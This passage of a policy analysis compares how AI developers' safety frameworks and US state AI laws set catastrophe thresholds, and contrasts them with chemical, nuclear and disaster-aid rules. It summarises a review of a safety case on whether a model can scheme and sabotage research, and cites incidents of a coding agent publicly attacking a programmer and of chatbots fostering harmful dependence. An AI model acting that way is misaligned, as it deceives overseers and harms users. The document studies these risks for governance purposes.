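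Harmful manipulation has no tier. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is at an early stage with this one. It also argues that risks such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns are best handled by monitoring a model after release, not by testing it beforehand. Its examples do not include a model that gradually makes individual users dependent on it without any coordinated campaign.

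OpenAI's public document lacks the measurable danger levels for manipulation that the Code asks for, so the public cannot tell how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI withheld it. The AI Office may have received more, because OpenAI describes the document as a summary of its EU safety framework.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributed the urgency to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

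The changes OpenAI announced concern how it develops models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists closer monitoring throughout development, earlier alignment and security safeguards, stricter controls on scaling up the later stages of training, and more computing power for studying how models reason. None of these would change how large a harm must be to count as severe, the fifth criterion or the exclusion of persuasion.

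The April 2025 thresholds remained in use that autumn. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model at the Critical level and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the threshold from the April 2025 version. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but two models reached that level while the rewrite was under way.

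OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, describes new layers of protection, including training without live internet access and "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These measures address events like the July break-in. OpenAI most likely still uses its April 2025 definition of severe harm, and there is no obvious reason for a rewrite prompted by the break-in to revisit persuasion.

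### Anthropic's two documents

The first version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, as examples of catastrophe. These figures are nearly the same as OpenAI's, and the policy did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Later versions rely mainly on descriptions of what a model can do.

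Those descriptions have a gap in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues found that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned advanced cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off deciding on a threshold, and that version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category without deciding. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards, whatever the results. Model A's attack on a power company is the kind of single catastrophe, rather than accumulating harm, that single-incident laws were written for, but the voluntary policy has no threshold for it.

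SB 53 fills part of that gap by requiring Anthropic to publish a framework for catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, including unsupervised cyberattacks. The company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The law made Anthropic's published commitments broader than its voluntary ones. A change in the law's counting rule could have a similar effect, since the framework has to cover whatever a state includes in "catastrophic risk".

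As a signatory of the EU's Code, Anthropic must also assess harmful manipulation. Its most detailed public evidence on gradual influence is a research paper that analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of disempowerment. If the rate of those signs rose, the Responsible Scaling Policy would not require the company to act.

### Google DeepMind's "severe scale"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of danger. In version 3.0 (September 2025), as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's cybersecurity levels describe what a model can do, whereas DeepMind's also depends on how much harm would result, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's.

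Version 3.0 also introduced a level for harmful manipulation, which includes the same test of severe scale. It applies to a model that could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it.

Much of this wording can cover harm that accumulates. A change "over the course of interactions" need not come from any one reply, so a reviewer could look at a year of conversations together. Expected harm, which weighs each possible harm by its probability, can also be added across users without identifying an event. If a model persuaded one in every thousand of its 50 million users to stop taking a necessary medicine, it would affect 50,000 people separately. The restriction to identified high-stakes contexts narrows this coverage, because DeepMind decides which contexts are on the list.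 If it listed only elections and medical decisions, a model that slowly turned users against their friends would not be covered.

In a 2025 paper on technical safety, which Barrett and colleagues quote in the review described below, DeepMind researchers describe severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but leave the exact threshold unspecified. They consider existential risks clearly severe. They also write that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm", and give the example of a fatal crash by a self-driving car, since cars with human drivers crash every day.

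The rule about regular harms is sensible for one crash, but applied to a total, it would make a harm less likely to count the more often it occurs. If self-driving cars killed 10,000 people a year in separate crashes, no single crash would be severe, and the paper gives no method for judging the 10,000 deaths together. Model B's thefts would probably be a regular harm too, because invoice fraud happens every day. The manipulation level is in some tension with this approach, because people change each other's beliefs constantly, and the danger comes from a model doing so on a much larger scale.

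DeepMind does not choose a number because it says that decision belongs to "society", guided by society's tolerance for risk. This is partly reasonable, since a company has no special authority to say how many deaths are acceptable. But DeepMind still has to decide whether each model has reached the threshold, and it cannot do so without some figure in mind.

### How outside reviewers filled the gap

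Outside safety specialists ran into this problem when they reviewed a safety case that DeepMind had published (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The six reviewers spent about four person-months on it over three months and had limited contact with DeepMind.

The safety case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation, and tests show that Gemini lacks the necessary abilities. The conclusion depends on the meaning of "severe harm", because a model that cannot cause a global disaster might still be able to cause a $50 million loss. The reviewers found examples of severe harm in the paper, including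 persuasion and cyberattacks, but no definition, figures or explanation of why lesser harms were left out.

They thought DeepMind was responsible for stating the scale of harm, since society has not agreed on one. Because DeepMind had not done this, they built a definition from New York's RAISE Act and the risk-assessment scale of the National Protective Security Authority, the British government body that advises organizations on physical and personnel security.

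| Source | Deaths and injuries | Money | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as the reviewers summarize it | More than 50 people dead or severely injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident |
| UK scale, "severe" level | 101–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds of economic impact | A single incident |
| The reviewers' definition | 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in losses | A single incident |

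In their technical review of the model's safety, the reviewers took the larger casualty figures from the British scale and set a money threshold close to those in both sources. They also adopted the single-incident clause found in both. They explain why they needed a definition but do not discuss this clause separately. New York had copied the clause from California as part of a larger block of text.

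The reviewers' definition does not fit this safety case especially well. DeepMind's threat models are sabotage of code, research and company decisions, and a model could do any of these through many small acts. The reviewers' analysis also includes gradual routes to harm, such as employees relying on AI so heavily that their safety checks weaken and a later model exploits the weakness. Their definition would count the later disaster but treat the slow loss of safety only as a cause of it.

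The reviewers argue against DeepMind's reasoning with two historical examples of severe harm that required no stealth. Only the first meets their own definition, which sets a threshold of $1 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, less than half of the threshold.

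They also could not establish whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 or published it only as research. The missing definition would matter less if the case was only research, but it would matter a great deal if a company relied on such a case before release, as OpenAI's November post suggests it now does with its own models.

### Meta and xAI

OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that its five criteria were "informed in part" by Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published two months earlier, in February 2025. Meta's framework included a test that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta applied the test to catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, and set no number of deaths or sum of money. OpenAI's preference for sudden harm therefore came from another company's voluntary policy, months before SB 53 became law.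 Meta has not signed the EU's Code, so it hasn't undertaken to assess manipulation either.

xAI's 2025 risk management framework came closer to the state laws. It set the threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It used the word "events" but not "a single incident". Because xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, it also has to assess manipulation in Europe.

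### Where accumulating harm goes instead

Developers assign harms that fall outside these documents to other rules and teams. For persuasion, OpenAI says it relies on its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, which bars them from manipulating political views. It also bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and has investigators who look for influence operations and other misuse. The company says that it also studies models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being, and supports technical standards and state laws on labeling AI-generated content.

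This work produces a good deal of public material. OpenAI links to a study of emotional use of its products and a report on malicious uses it had disrupted. It has since published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. Outsiders can learn more about accumulating harm from these publications than they would from any incident report under SB 53.

Under OpenAI's main framework, when a model may have reached a High level in cybersecurity, staff write a report on its capabilities, senior employees review the report, and the company may not release the model until safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also promises to publish the results of its tests. A study finding that a model had made lonely users lonelier would not start this procedure. The company might change the model in response, perhaps quickly, but it has not said in advance what finding would make it hold back a release.

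Barrett and colleagues describe a similar division at DeepMind. The Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse, AI research and misalignment. Other DeepMind work also discusses harm from mistakes and "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many agents and fall outside the framework. Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that developers typically base their capability tests on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. He treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk. His definition of catastrophe includes severe disruption of the global social and political order as well as millions of deaths, so it can cover harms that OpenAI's definition, which is based on deaths and financial losses, would miss.

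Developers defend the division partly on the grounds that a short list lets the best evaluators concentrate on the outcomes that would be hardest to recover from, and that a company treating every harm as a potential catastrophe might prepare badly for all of them. This is a good reason for a high threshold, but a weaker reason for counting only harm from single incidents, because thousands of deaths spread across separate events are as large a harm as the same number in one day.

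The argument that such harms need a response from society is weaker. Cyberattacks also need one, in the form of police work and software updates, yet OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity capability. Its safeguards for models at the High cybersecurity level include contributing to better public policy on cyberdefense.

OpenAI's argument about timing is stronger. A laboratory can test before release whether a model finds software flaws, but dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop and may vary with the user's circumstances, so monitoring after release is the natural way to detect it. A company that relies on monitoring can still set a threshold, for example by promising to restrict a feature if a measured rate of dependence doubles within six months. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to withhold a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels", but it sets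 no such level for harmful manipulation.

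## Event thresholds in nuclear, industrial and disaster law

Europe's rules on chemical accidents, the international scale for nuclear events, and American rules on nuclear compensation and disaster aid have all assessed harm by the event since long before frontier AI models existed. Most set much lower harm thresholds than the AI laws do, and the chemical and nuclear rules operate alongside separate rules for harm that builds up slowly.

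### Chemical accidents under Seveso III

In 1976 a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud of dioxin. The EU's current law on such accidents, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is known as Seveso III. It defines a major accident as "an occurrence such as a major emission, fire, or explosion" that results from uncontrolled developments at a covered plant, involves dangerous substances and seriously endangers health or the environment.

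This definition has no minimum number of deaths. The directive covers plants based on the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, much as the state AI laws cover developers based on the computing power they use. Every covered operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and must write a prevention policy. Operators with the largest stocks must also send the authorities a safety report that identifies possible accident scenarios. Operators must therefore plan for an explosion that might kill three workers, whereas a developer's framework under SB 53 can leave out an accident that might kill 40 people.

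The numbers matter only after an accident. Operators must tell the national authority about every major accident, but member states have to notify the European Commission only of those that meet the European Union's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* (2012), which form Annex VI of the directive. Any one of these results is enough:

- one death;
- six injured people on the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours;
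- €2 million of property damage on the site, or €500,000 outside it;
- a home outside the site that people can no longer use;
- an evacuation of more than two hours that adds up to at least 500 person-hours, or a loss of water, power, gas or telephone service that adds up to 1,000;
- specified damage to nature, such as significant or long-term harm to 10 kilometers of river;
- effects in another country.

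A fire, explosion or spill also qualifies if it involves at least 5% of the quantity that puts a plant in the directive's upper tier, even if it hurts nobody.

The person-hours test adds up small harms. If the police move 200 people out of their homes for two and a half hours, the total is 500 person-hours and the accident qualifies, even if no one suffers any other harm. The state AI laws also add up losses across the victims of one incident, but the total matters only if it exceeds $1 billion.

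The member state has up to a year to send the Commission a report on the accident, with an analysis and recommendations. It should also report technically interesting near misses, even if they meet none of the criteria. The Commission keeps these reports in a database and must publish the non-confidential parts. In California, by contrast, individual incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

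The directive's definition of a major accident covers danger that is "immediate or delayed", so a single escape of a carcinogen counts even if the cancers appear 20 years later. However, the danger must result from an uncontrolled occurrence. If a factory releases a little solvent vapor every working day as part of its normal process, the directive does not treat the emissions as a major accident, however many people they eventually make ill.

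The criteria also do not add up harm across accidents. If ten leaks each put five workers in hospital, none would meet the six-person test. The national authority would still learn of any that were major accidents, and the directive requires it to make extra inspections after serious accidents, near misses and breaches of the rules.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, gives a nuclear event a public rating from 1 to 7. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, still refers to the 2008 edition of the rules, the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*.

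Each level of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". One death from radiation is enough for Level 4. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a Level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a Level 7.

Raters judge the largest accidents by how much radioactive material escaped, expressed as an equivalent quantity of iodine-131, rather than by the doses people received. The boundaries between Levels 4, 5, 6 and 7 are about 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels. The IAEA explains that prompt evacuation can keep doses low after a severe accident, so a rating based on doses would make the accident look minor. SB 53's incident definition has the same weakness because most of its items require someone to be hurt.

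For smaller events, the rating depends on the dose and the number of people exposed. Exposing one member of the public to more than the legal annual limit is a Level 1 event. The rating rises to Level 2 if 10 or more people receive such a dose and to Level 3 if 100 or more do. Only doses from "the single event being rated (i.e. excluding cumulative exposure)" count toward these increases. Cumulative exposure above the annual limit is Level 1 regardless of how many people receive it.

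Suppose a plant releases radioactive gas one afternoon and 100 neighbors each receive slightly more than a year's permitted dose. On the dose criteria, that is Level 3. If the plant instead leaks slowly and the same 100 people receive the same dose over twelve months, it is Level 1. The two-level gap represents about a hundredfold difference in severity, although each neighbor has received the same amount of radiation. The difference between Model A and Model B is similar, except that the slow leak still gets a rating.

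The scale does not combine repeated failures into one larger event, but raters can give a later failure a higher rating than the first. At a power reactor, they can raise an event by one level if the operator's safety culture contributed to it. The signs they may consider include an accumulation of human errors and the recurrence of an event that the operator had not taken adequate care to learn from.

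Raters also apply the scale to events without actual consequences, which can reach Level 3. The manual gives two examples rated Level 1. In one, staff left four valves closed after a test, so a reactor ran for 18 days without the spray system that protects its containment building. In the other, inspectors found that a plant's design might not protect its safety equipment from internal flooding. If an AI developer discovered that a safeguard against weapons questions had been off for 18 days, none of the three state laws would require it to report the lapse unless harm had followed or a model had caused the lapse by deceiving the company.

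A single event can also last several days. The manual describes two people who took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine for scrap and broke open its radioactive source. Fragments passed to several families over five days, and four people died. The manual rates this as one event at Level 5 because every exposure came from the same broken source.

A rating has little legal effect. The scale is a tool for explaining events to the public, and the manual states that it is not a formal reporting system. Countries are encouraged, but not obliged, to tell each other about events of Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible. Because a rating triggers no fine or payment, raters can issue a provisional figure early and correct it later, which is harder to do under a legal threshold with penalties. The scale also excludes malicious acts, which make up a large share of what the AI laws are meant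 to prevent.

### "Extraordinary nuclear occurrences" in US law

The Price-Anderson Act governs insurance and compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. After the worst accidents, it makes claims easier to win. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets a two-part test for identifying these accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that both parts are met.

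The first part concerns radiation outside the plant's boundary. It can be met if, for example, at least one person there received or might receive 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid (a rem is an older unit of radiation dose, equal to 10 millisieverts), or if at least 100 square meters of land is contaminated above set levels.

The second part concerns damage, and any of these findings is enough:

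1. within 30 days of the event, five or more people outside the plant die or go to hospital with physical injuries from the material;
2. one person loses $2.5 million or more, or everyone together loses $5 million or more;
3. at least 50 people each lose $5,000 or more, and the total is at least $1 million.

The last finding covers losses spread over a neighborhood. If 200 households each lost $5,000, the event would qualify with a total of $1 million, far below the $5 million in the second finding. Model B's thefts take only $300 from each victim, so they would fail the $5,000 test. They would still pass the $5 million test at the 16,667th theft if the law treated them as a single event.

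Whether it would do so depends on the counting rule, which requires the radiation to come from "an event comprised of one or more related happenings". Two leaks in one week from the same cracked pipe could count together. The first version of SB 1047 applied nearly the same idea to cyberattacks with the phrase "multiple related incidents", and insurers have long argued over similar wording. Thefts on behalf of thousands of unconnected users would be hard to describe as related happenings.

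According to an NRC notice from 2000, the finding means that the people and companies the act indemnifies give up certain legal defenses. Claimants must still sue for compensation, and defendants can still dispute the injury, its cause and the amount. Without the finding, claimants can bring an ordinary lawsuit but face all the usual defenses. The threshold therefore helps victims, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected a careful AI developer from claims once the harm was large enough.

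The test handles slow harm poorly. Radiation-induced cancers usually take years to appear, so they fall outside the 30-day limit. The financial findings count lost or contaminated property and the cost of protective measures, but not illness. A release that caused only cancers 15 years later could therefore fail the damage part. However, a release large enough to meet the first part would probably also force people to leave their homes or clean their land, and those costs would count.

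If the NRC publishes a notice asking the public for information about an event and makes no finding within 90 days, the event counts as not extraordinary unless the NRC extends the time. This deadline suits an explosion better than an injury that researchers take years to trace. The dollar figures have not changed since 1968, so inflation has made them much easier to reach.

### Disaster aid

When a governor asks for a major disaster declaration, which makes federal aid available, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises the president on whether to grant it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* lists what FEMA considers.

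For aid to repair public property, FEMA divides the estimated cost of the assistance by the state's population and compares the result with an indicator of $1 per person, adjusted every year for inflation. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Impact Indicator* (2023) gives $1.84 for disasters from October 2023, and PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*, a summary of federal notices, gives $2.01 for disasters from October 2026. At about $2 per person, a flood causing $20 million of damage would exceed the indicator in a state of 3 million people, where the threshold is $6 million, but not in California, where about 39 million people raise it to $78 million. FEMA also sets a minimum of $1 million for each disaster.

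Unlike the state AI laws, this rule measures harm against the victims' ability to pay for it. It is also only an indicator, so FEMA can recommend aid when damage is concentrated in one county, even if the statewide figure is low. For aid to individuals, FEMA mainly considers how much revenue the state could raise and how much damage insurance won't cover. It also considers deaths and injuries, but the regulation sets no threshold for them.

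FEMA assesses disasters one at a time but takes recent ones into account. For public property it considers other disasters in the state during the previous 12 months, and for individuals it asks for a history covering 24 months. If three storms hit the state of 3 million within nine months and each cost $5 million, none would reach the $6 million indicator. FEMA would not simply add the costs together to get $15 million. When it assessed the third storm, however, it would consider the earlier two and how much of its own money the state had already spent, since that spending leaves the state with less for the third.

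A similar rule affects how the federal government and the state split the cost. FEMA may recommend a larger federal share for a very expensive disaster, and its *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets the indicator for 2026 at $189 per person. Here too, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), FEMA considers the effect of major disasters in the state over the preceding 12 months.

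The Stafford Act, which governs these declarations, lists drought alongside hurricanes and earthquakes, so slow disasters can qualify. A drought has no obvious first day, but it has a recognizable cause and region, so it is easier to treat as one disaster than a gradual change in how millions of people use chatbots.

### How much harm each threshold requires

| Threshold | Deaths or injuries | Money | Counting rule | What it triggers |
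|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident | Safety frameworks, assessments, some incident reports |
| Seveso III, Annex VI | One death, or one to six people in hospital | €500,000 off site, €2 million on site | One accident | Notification to the European Commission |
| INES | One radiation death for Level 4; doses alone for lower levels | None | One event; Level 1 for cumulative exposure | A public rating |
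| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Five deaths or hospital stays off site within 30 days | $5 million in total, or less if 50 people share it | One event made up of related happenings | Loss of some legal defenses |
| US disaster declaration (public property) | No set number | About $2 per resident | One disaster, considered with recent ones | Federal aid |

Like the older thresholds, those in the state AI laws are defined by an event, but they require much more harm. Their casualty threshold is ten times the Price-Anderson figure and about fifty times Seveso's. Their $1 billion damage threshold is more than a thousand times Seveso's figure for off-site damage.

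This comparison is slightly unfair to the AI laws, because some of their reporting duties apply when one person is injured, and the EU's AI Act, like Seveso, requires a report after a single death. The difference is greatest in planning. Seveso's numbers don't affect which accidents an operator must prepare for, while the state AI laws use the same number to determine what developers plan for and to define one kind of incident they report.

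There are good reasons to set a higher threshold for AI. A chemical accident happens at a specific site, usually to people the operator can find. A chatbot with 300 million users will have some connection to many deaths by coincidence alone, and a developer that had to plan for every such death would again have to assess everything.

But counting by the event hides patterns of accidents more when the threshold is high. Suppose 20 separate accidents at European chemical plants kill two people each in one year. No rule adds the deaths together, but the Commission receives 20 notifications, and anyone who reads its database can see that 40 people have died and look for a common cause. If a model caused 20 separate accidents with two deaths each, and none involved a loss of control or stolen weights, the state AI laws would not require any reports, because their threshold is 51 deaths.

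Even a low threshold would not cover the smallest harms. Each of Model B's $300 thefts would be too small for Seveso's property test, and no plausible reporting rule would require 5 million notifications.

### Rules for the slow version of the same hazard

Radiation and chemicals can also harm people gradually, and lawmakers dealt with that in separate rules. The central rule for radiation is an annual dose limit, which the NRC has for decades set at 5 rem to the whole body for a nuclear worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. Operators must monitor workers who are likely to receive significant doses, and doses from different days count toward the same annual total.

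In the Price-Anderson regulation, the NRC explains that it did not use its ordinary limits to identify an extraordinary occurrence because it had set them with a large safety margin and for other purposes. A release above an ordinary limit may be cause for concern, but the NRC would not expect it to do substantial damage unless it exceeded the limit many times over. The whole-body threshold of 20 rem is four times a worker's annual limit and 200 times the public's. The NRC could set the threshold this high because lower exposures were already subject to limits.

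INES depends on the dose limits even more closely, because it defines some of its levels by them. The lowest levels begin where someone exceeds an annual limit, and one test for Level 3 is a dose ten times a worker's annual limit. A slow exposure that goes over the limit therefore becomes a rated event, although only at Level 1.

Chemicals have similar pairs of rules. US workplace law limits exposure to benzene, a solvent that causes leukemia, to an average of one part per million over an eight-hour shift and five parts per million over any 15 minutes. A factory that gives off vapor every day may also need a permit under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, which limits what a plant can release and requires it to monitor its emissions. Seveso III leaves EU workplace safety law in force and requires inspectors to coordinate their visits with those under other EU laws where possible.

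According to its recitals, the directive should exclude an industrial activity only if other legislation provides an equivalent level of safety, and the Commission should keep looking for significant gaps. For example, it excludes hazards from radioactive substances, which have their own EU rules. California's legislature did not ask whether existing law dealt equally well with the harms that SB 53's single-incident clause excludes, or direct any agency to check.

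Some reporting laws cover both accidents and illnesses that develop slowly. In Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 require employers to report deaths and serious injuries from workplace accidents. Employers must also report certain diseases, such as occupational asthma, once a doctor has diagnosed them in a worker whose job involves a specified kind of exposure. No one has to identify an accident that caused the disease or the day it began.

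Disaster aid doesn't fit this pattern. The declaration rules have no matching limit on gradual losses, and FEMA instead considers recent disasters when it assesses a new one. Event thresholds are therefore paired with limits on gradual harm for radiation and chemicals, where the same companies cause both sudden and slow harm, but not in general.

It is also uncertain how well the pairs have worked. Seveso III's recitals say the previous directive made accidents less likely, but also that a review found the rate of major accidents stable. Rules on gradual harm often came late, and a law on sudden harm does not ensure that they will follow. Doctors had linked asbestos to lung disease for decades before governments restricted it effectively, and accident laws did nothing to speed that up.

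For AI, the rules on small harms spread across many users are incomplete. The EU's Digital Services Act does not cover every chatbot, and the ordinary laws that still apply in the three US states mostly don't require developers to measure such harms or keep them below a set level.

### Whether AI harm can have a dose limit

A defender of the single-incident clause can answer that legislators could write dose limits only because radiation has a measurable dose. A worker can wear a badge that records exposure, and regulators can add readings from March and October because they treat a millisievert as having the same long-term effect in either month. Scientists can estimate that effect from studies of people exposed to much higher doses, especially survivors of the atomic bombings. A common estimate is that a dose of one sievert, or 100 rem, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime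 risk of dying of cancer. On that estimate, a year at the worker's limit of 5 rem adds about 0.25 points, or one chance in 400.

AI conversations lack both the unit and the estimate. A company can count the hours a user spends with its chatbot, but nobody knows what an hour does to them. A 200-hour limit would treat someone who spent 300 hours practicing Spanish the same as someone who spent 300 hours having a delusion confirmed. Adding up replies would not give the dose either if their order matters, as it does in Li and colleagues' example. The warning signs Anthropic counted in Claude's conversations are closer to exposure than to injury.

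Knowledge about radiation is less complete than this argument suggests. Estimates of the harm from small doses are extrapolated from larger ones, and scientists disagree about them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider relying on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose down to zero. The Price-Anderson regulation states that its figures do not mark a threshold for biological damage. Regulators set limits anyway and added safety margins for what they did not know. But they knew that high doses killed people, and they could measure low doses with an instrument. No instrument measures a loss of independent judgment, so the objection is strong for standing conditions.

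It is much weaker for accumulating harm that consists of separate losses. Model B's thefts are in dollars, which anyone can add up, and wrongful loan refusals and the medication errors that hospitals record can be added up too. A regulator wouldn't need a dose-response relation to know that a second $300 theft is about as bad as the first, but it would need a way to find the thefts and link them to the model.

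The dose limits are also a less obvious model for an aggregation clause because they limit what each person receives, not the total across a population. A plant could give 100,000 neighbors 0.9 millisieverts each in a year without exceeding the public's annual limit of one millisievert (0.1 rem). Multiplying the total dose by the 5% estimate gives four or five extra deaths from cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most countries' limits, advises against calculating deaths this way from very small doses to large populations, because the result is too uncertain. US operators must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, which helps reduce the total, but the law sets no number of expected deaths at which a slow release becomes a catastrophe.

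The older rules dealt with slow harm mostly by limiting each person's share of it. The equivalent for Model B is the ordinary law against each $300 theft. But that law applies to the thief, whereas a nuclear operator must itself measure exposures and keep them within the limit before anyone falls ill.

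## A test of ten incidents

Model B and its $300 thefts are invented, and a definition that fails on an invented case could still work well enough on the harm that AI actually does. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action.

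Two of the five involved accumulating harm: large numbers of sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, and signs of psychosis and other distress among chatbot users. Neither would fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk even if the single-incident clause were deleted.

### The eight criteria

The team began with 27 possible tests, which it drew from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for disease outbreaks, banks and cyberattacks. It kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and could work with the few facts available early on. A reviewer asks these questions in order:

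1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or has a developer lost control of its system? If so, the reviewer escalates at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Is the incident part of a wider pattern? If so, the reviewer assesses the whole pattern as one incident from here on.
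5. Has any category of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Has the harm crossed borders, or is it spreading in a way that one country cannot contain?
7. Is some of the harm permanent, with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that could happen again elsewhere? If so, the reviewer issues an alert.

The third question follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.

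| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by a state-backed group using Claude Code | Escalate | Attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualized images made with Grok | Escalate | Many images grouped together, with victims in many countries |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss, fixed within hours |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Many cases grouped together, some of them deaths |
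| Coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | One victim, but it could happen on a larger scale |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | No action | No evidence that AI was involved |
| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | No action | Military use |
| School shooting in British Columbia by a user OpenAI allegedly did not report to police | No action | AI might have given warning but was not a cause |
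| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
| Russian-linked websites meant to contaminate AI training data | Escalate | Part of the same campaign, and hard to reverse |

The last two rows overlap because the websites were part of the influence campaign, so the five escalations come from four unrelated cases. The team estimated the harm in the military case at level 5, the top of the scale, but discarded the case because it was military. This contradicts the criteria, which exclude no field of use.

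### Grouping incidents by shared cause

The fourth question allows small harms to count together. Gomez and colleagues recognize three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time limit:

- a technical cause, such as the same model, training data or software component, with about 30 days between incidents;
- a contextual cause, such as the same type of product or the same group of users, with about 60 days;
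- a capability cause, meaning the same behavior in models from different companies, with about 90 days.

The time limits are longer where a link takes longer to notice. If one person is hospitalized in March after months with a flattering chatbot, and the same happens to another person with a rival's chatbot in May, the two cases count together under the capability rule. They would not count together if the second case came in August and nothing similar had happened in between.

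Grouping related incidents in step 4 changed the outcome for the Grok images and the psychological harm. A reviewer looking at one Grok image would see level 2 or 3 harm to one person, too little to escalate on severity, but the images together had prompted regulators in twelve jurisdictions to open investigations. Likewise, a single troubled conversation with a chatbot is not an international matter. Step 4 also grouped the Russian incidents, but this was not decisive, because one sponsor had directed them and the contamination of training data crossed borders.

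By itself, a company can usually group incidents that have a technical cause, as xAI, Grok's developer, could have done with the images. But no single company can see that users of several chatbots are becoming deluded in similar ways. That would take a body with access to all the companies' records, and none exists.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted of themselves. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That rate would amount to about 160,000 images in a day. Other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok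 AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which carried the same story.

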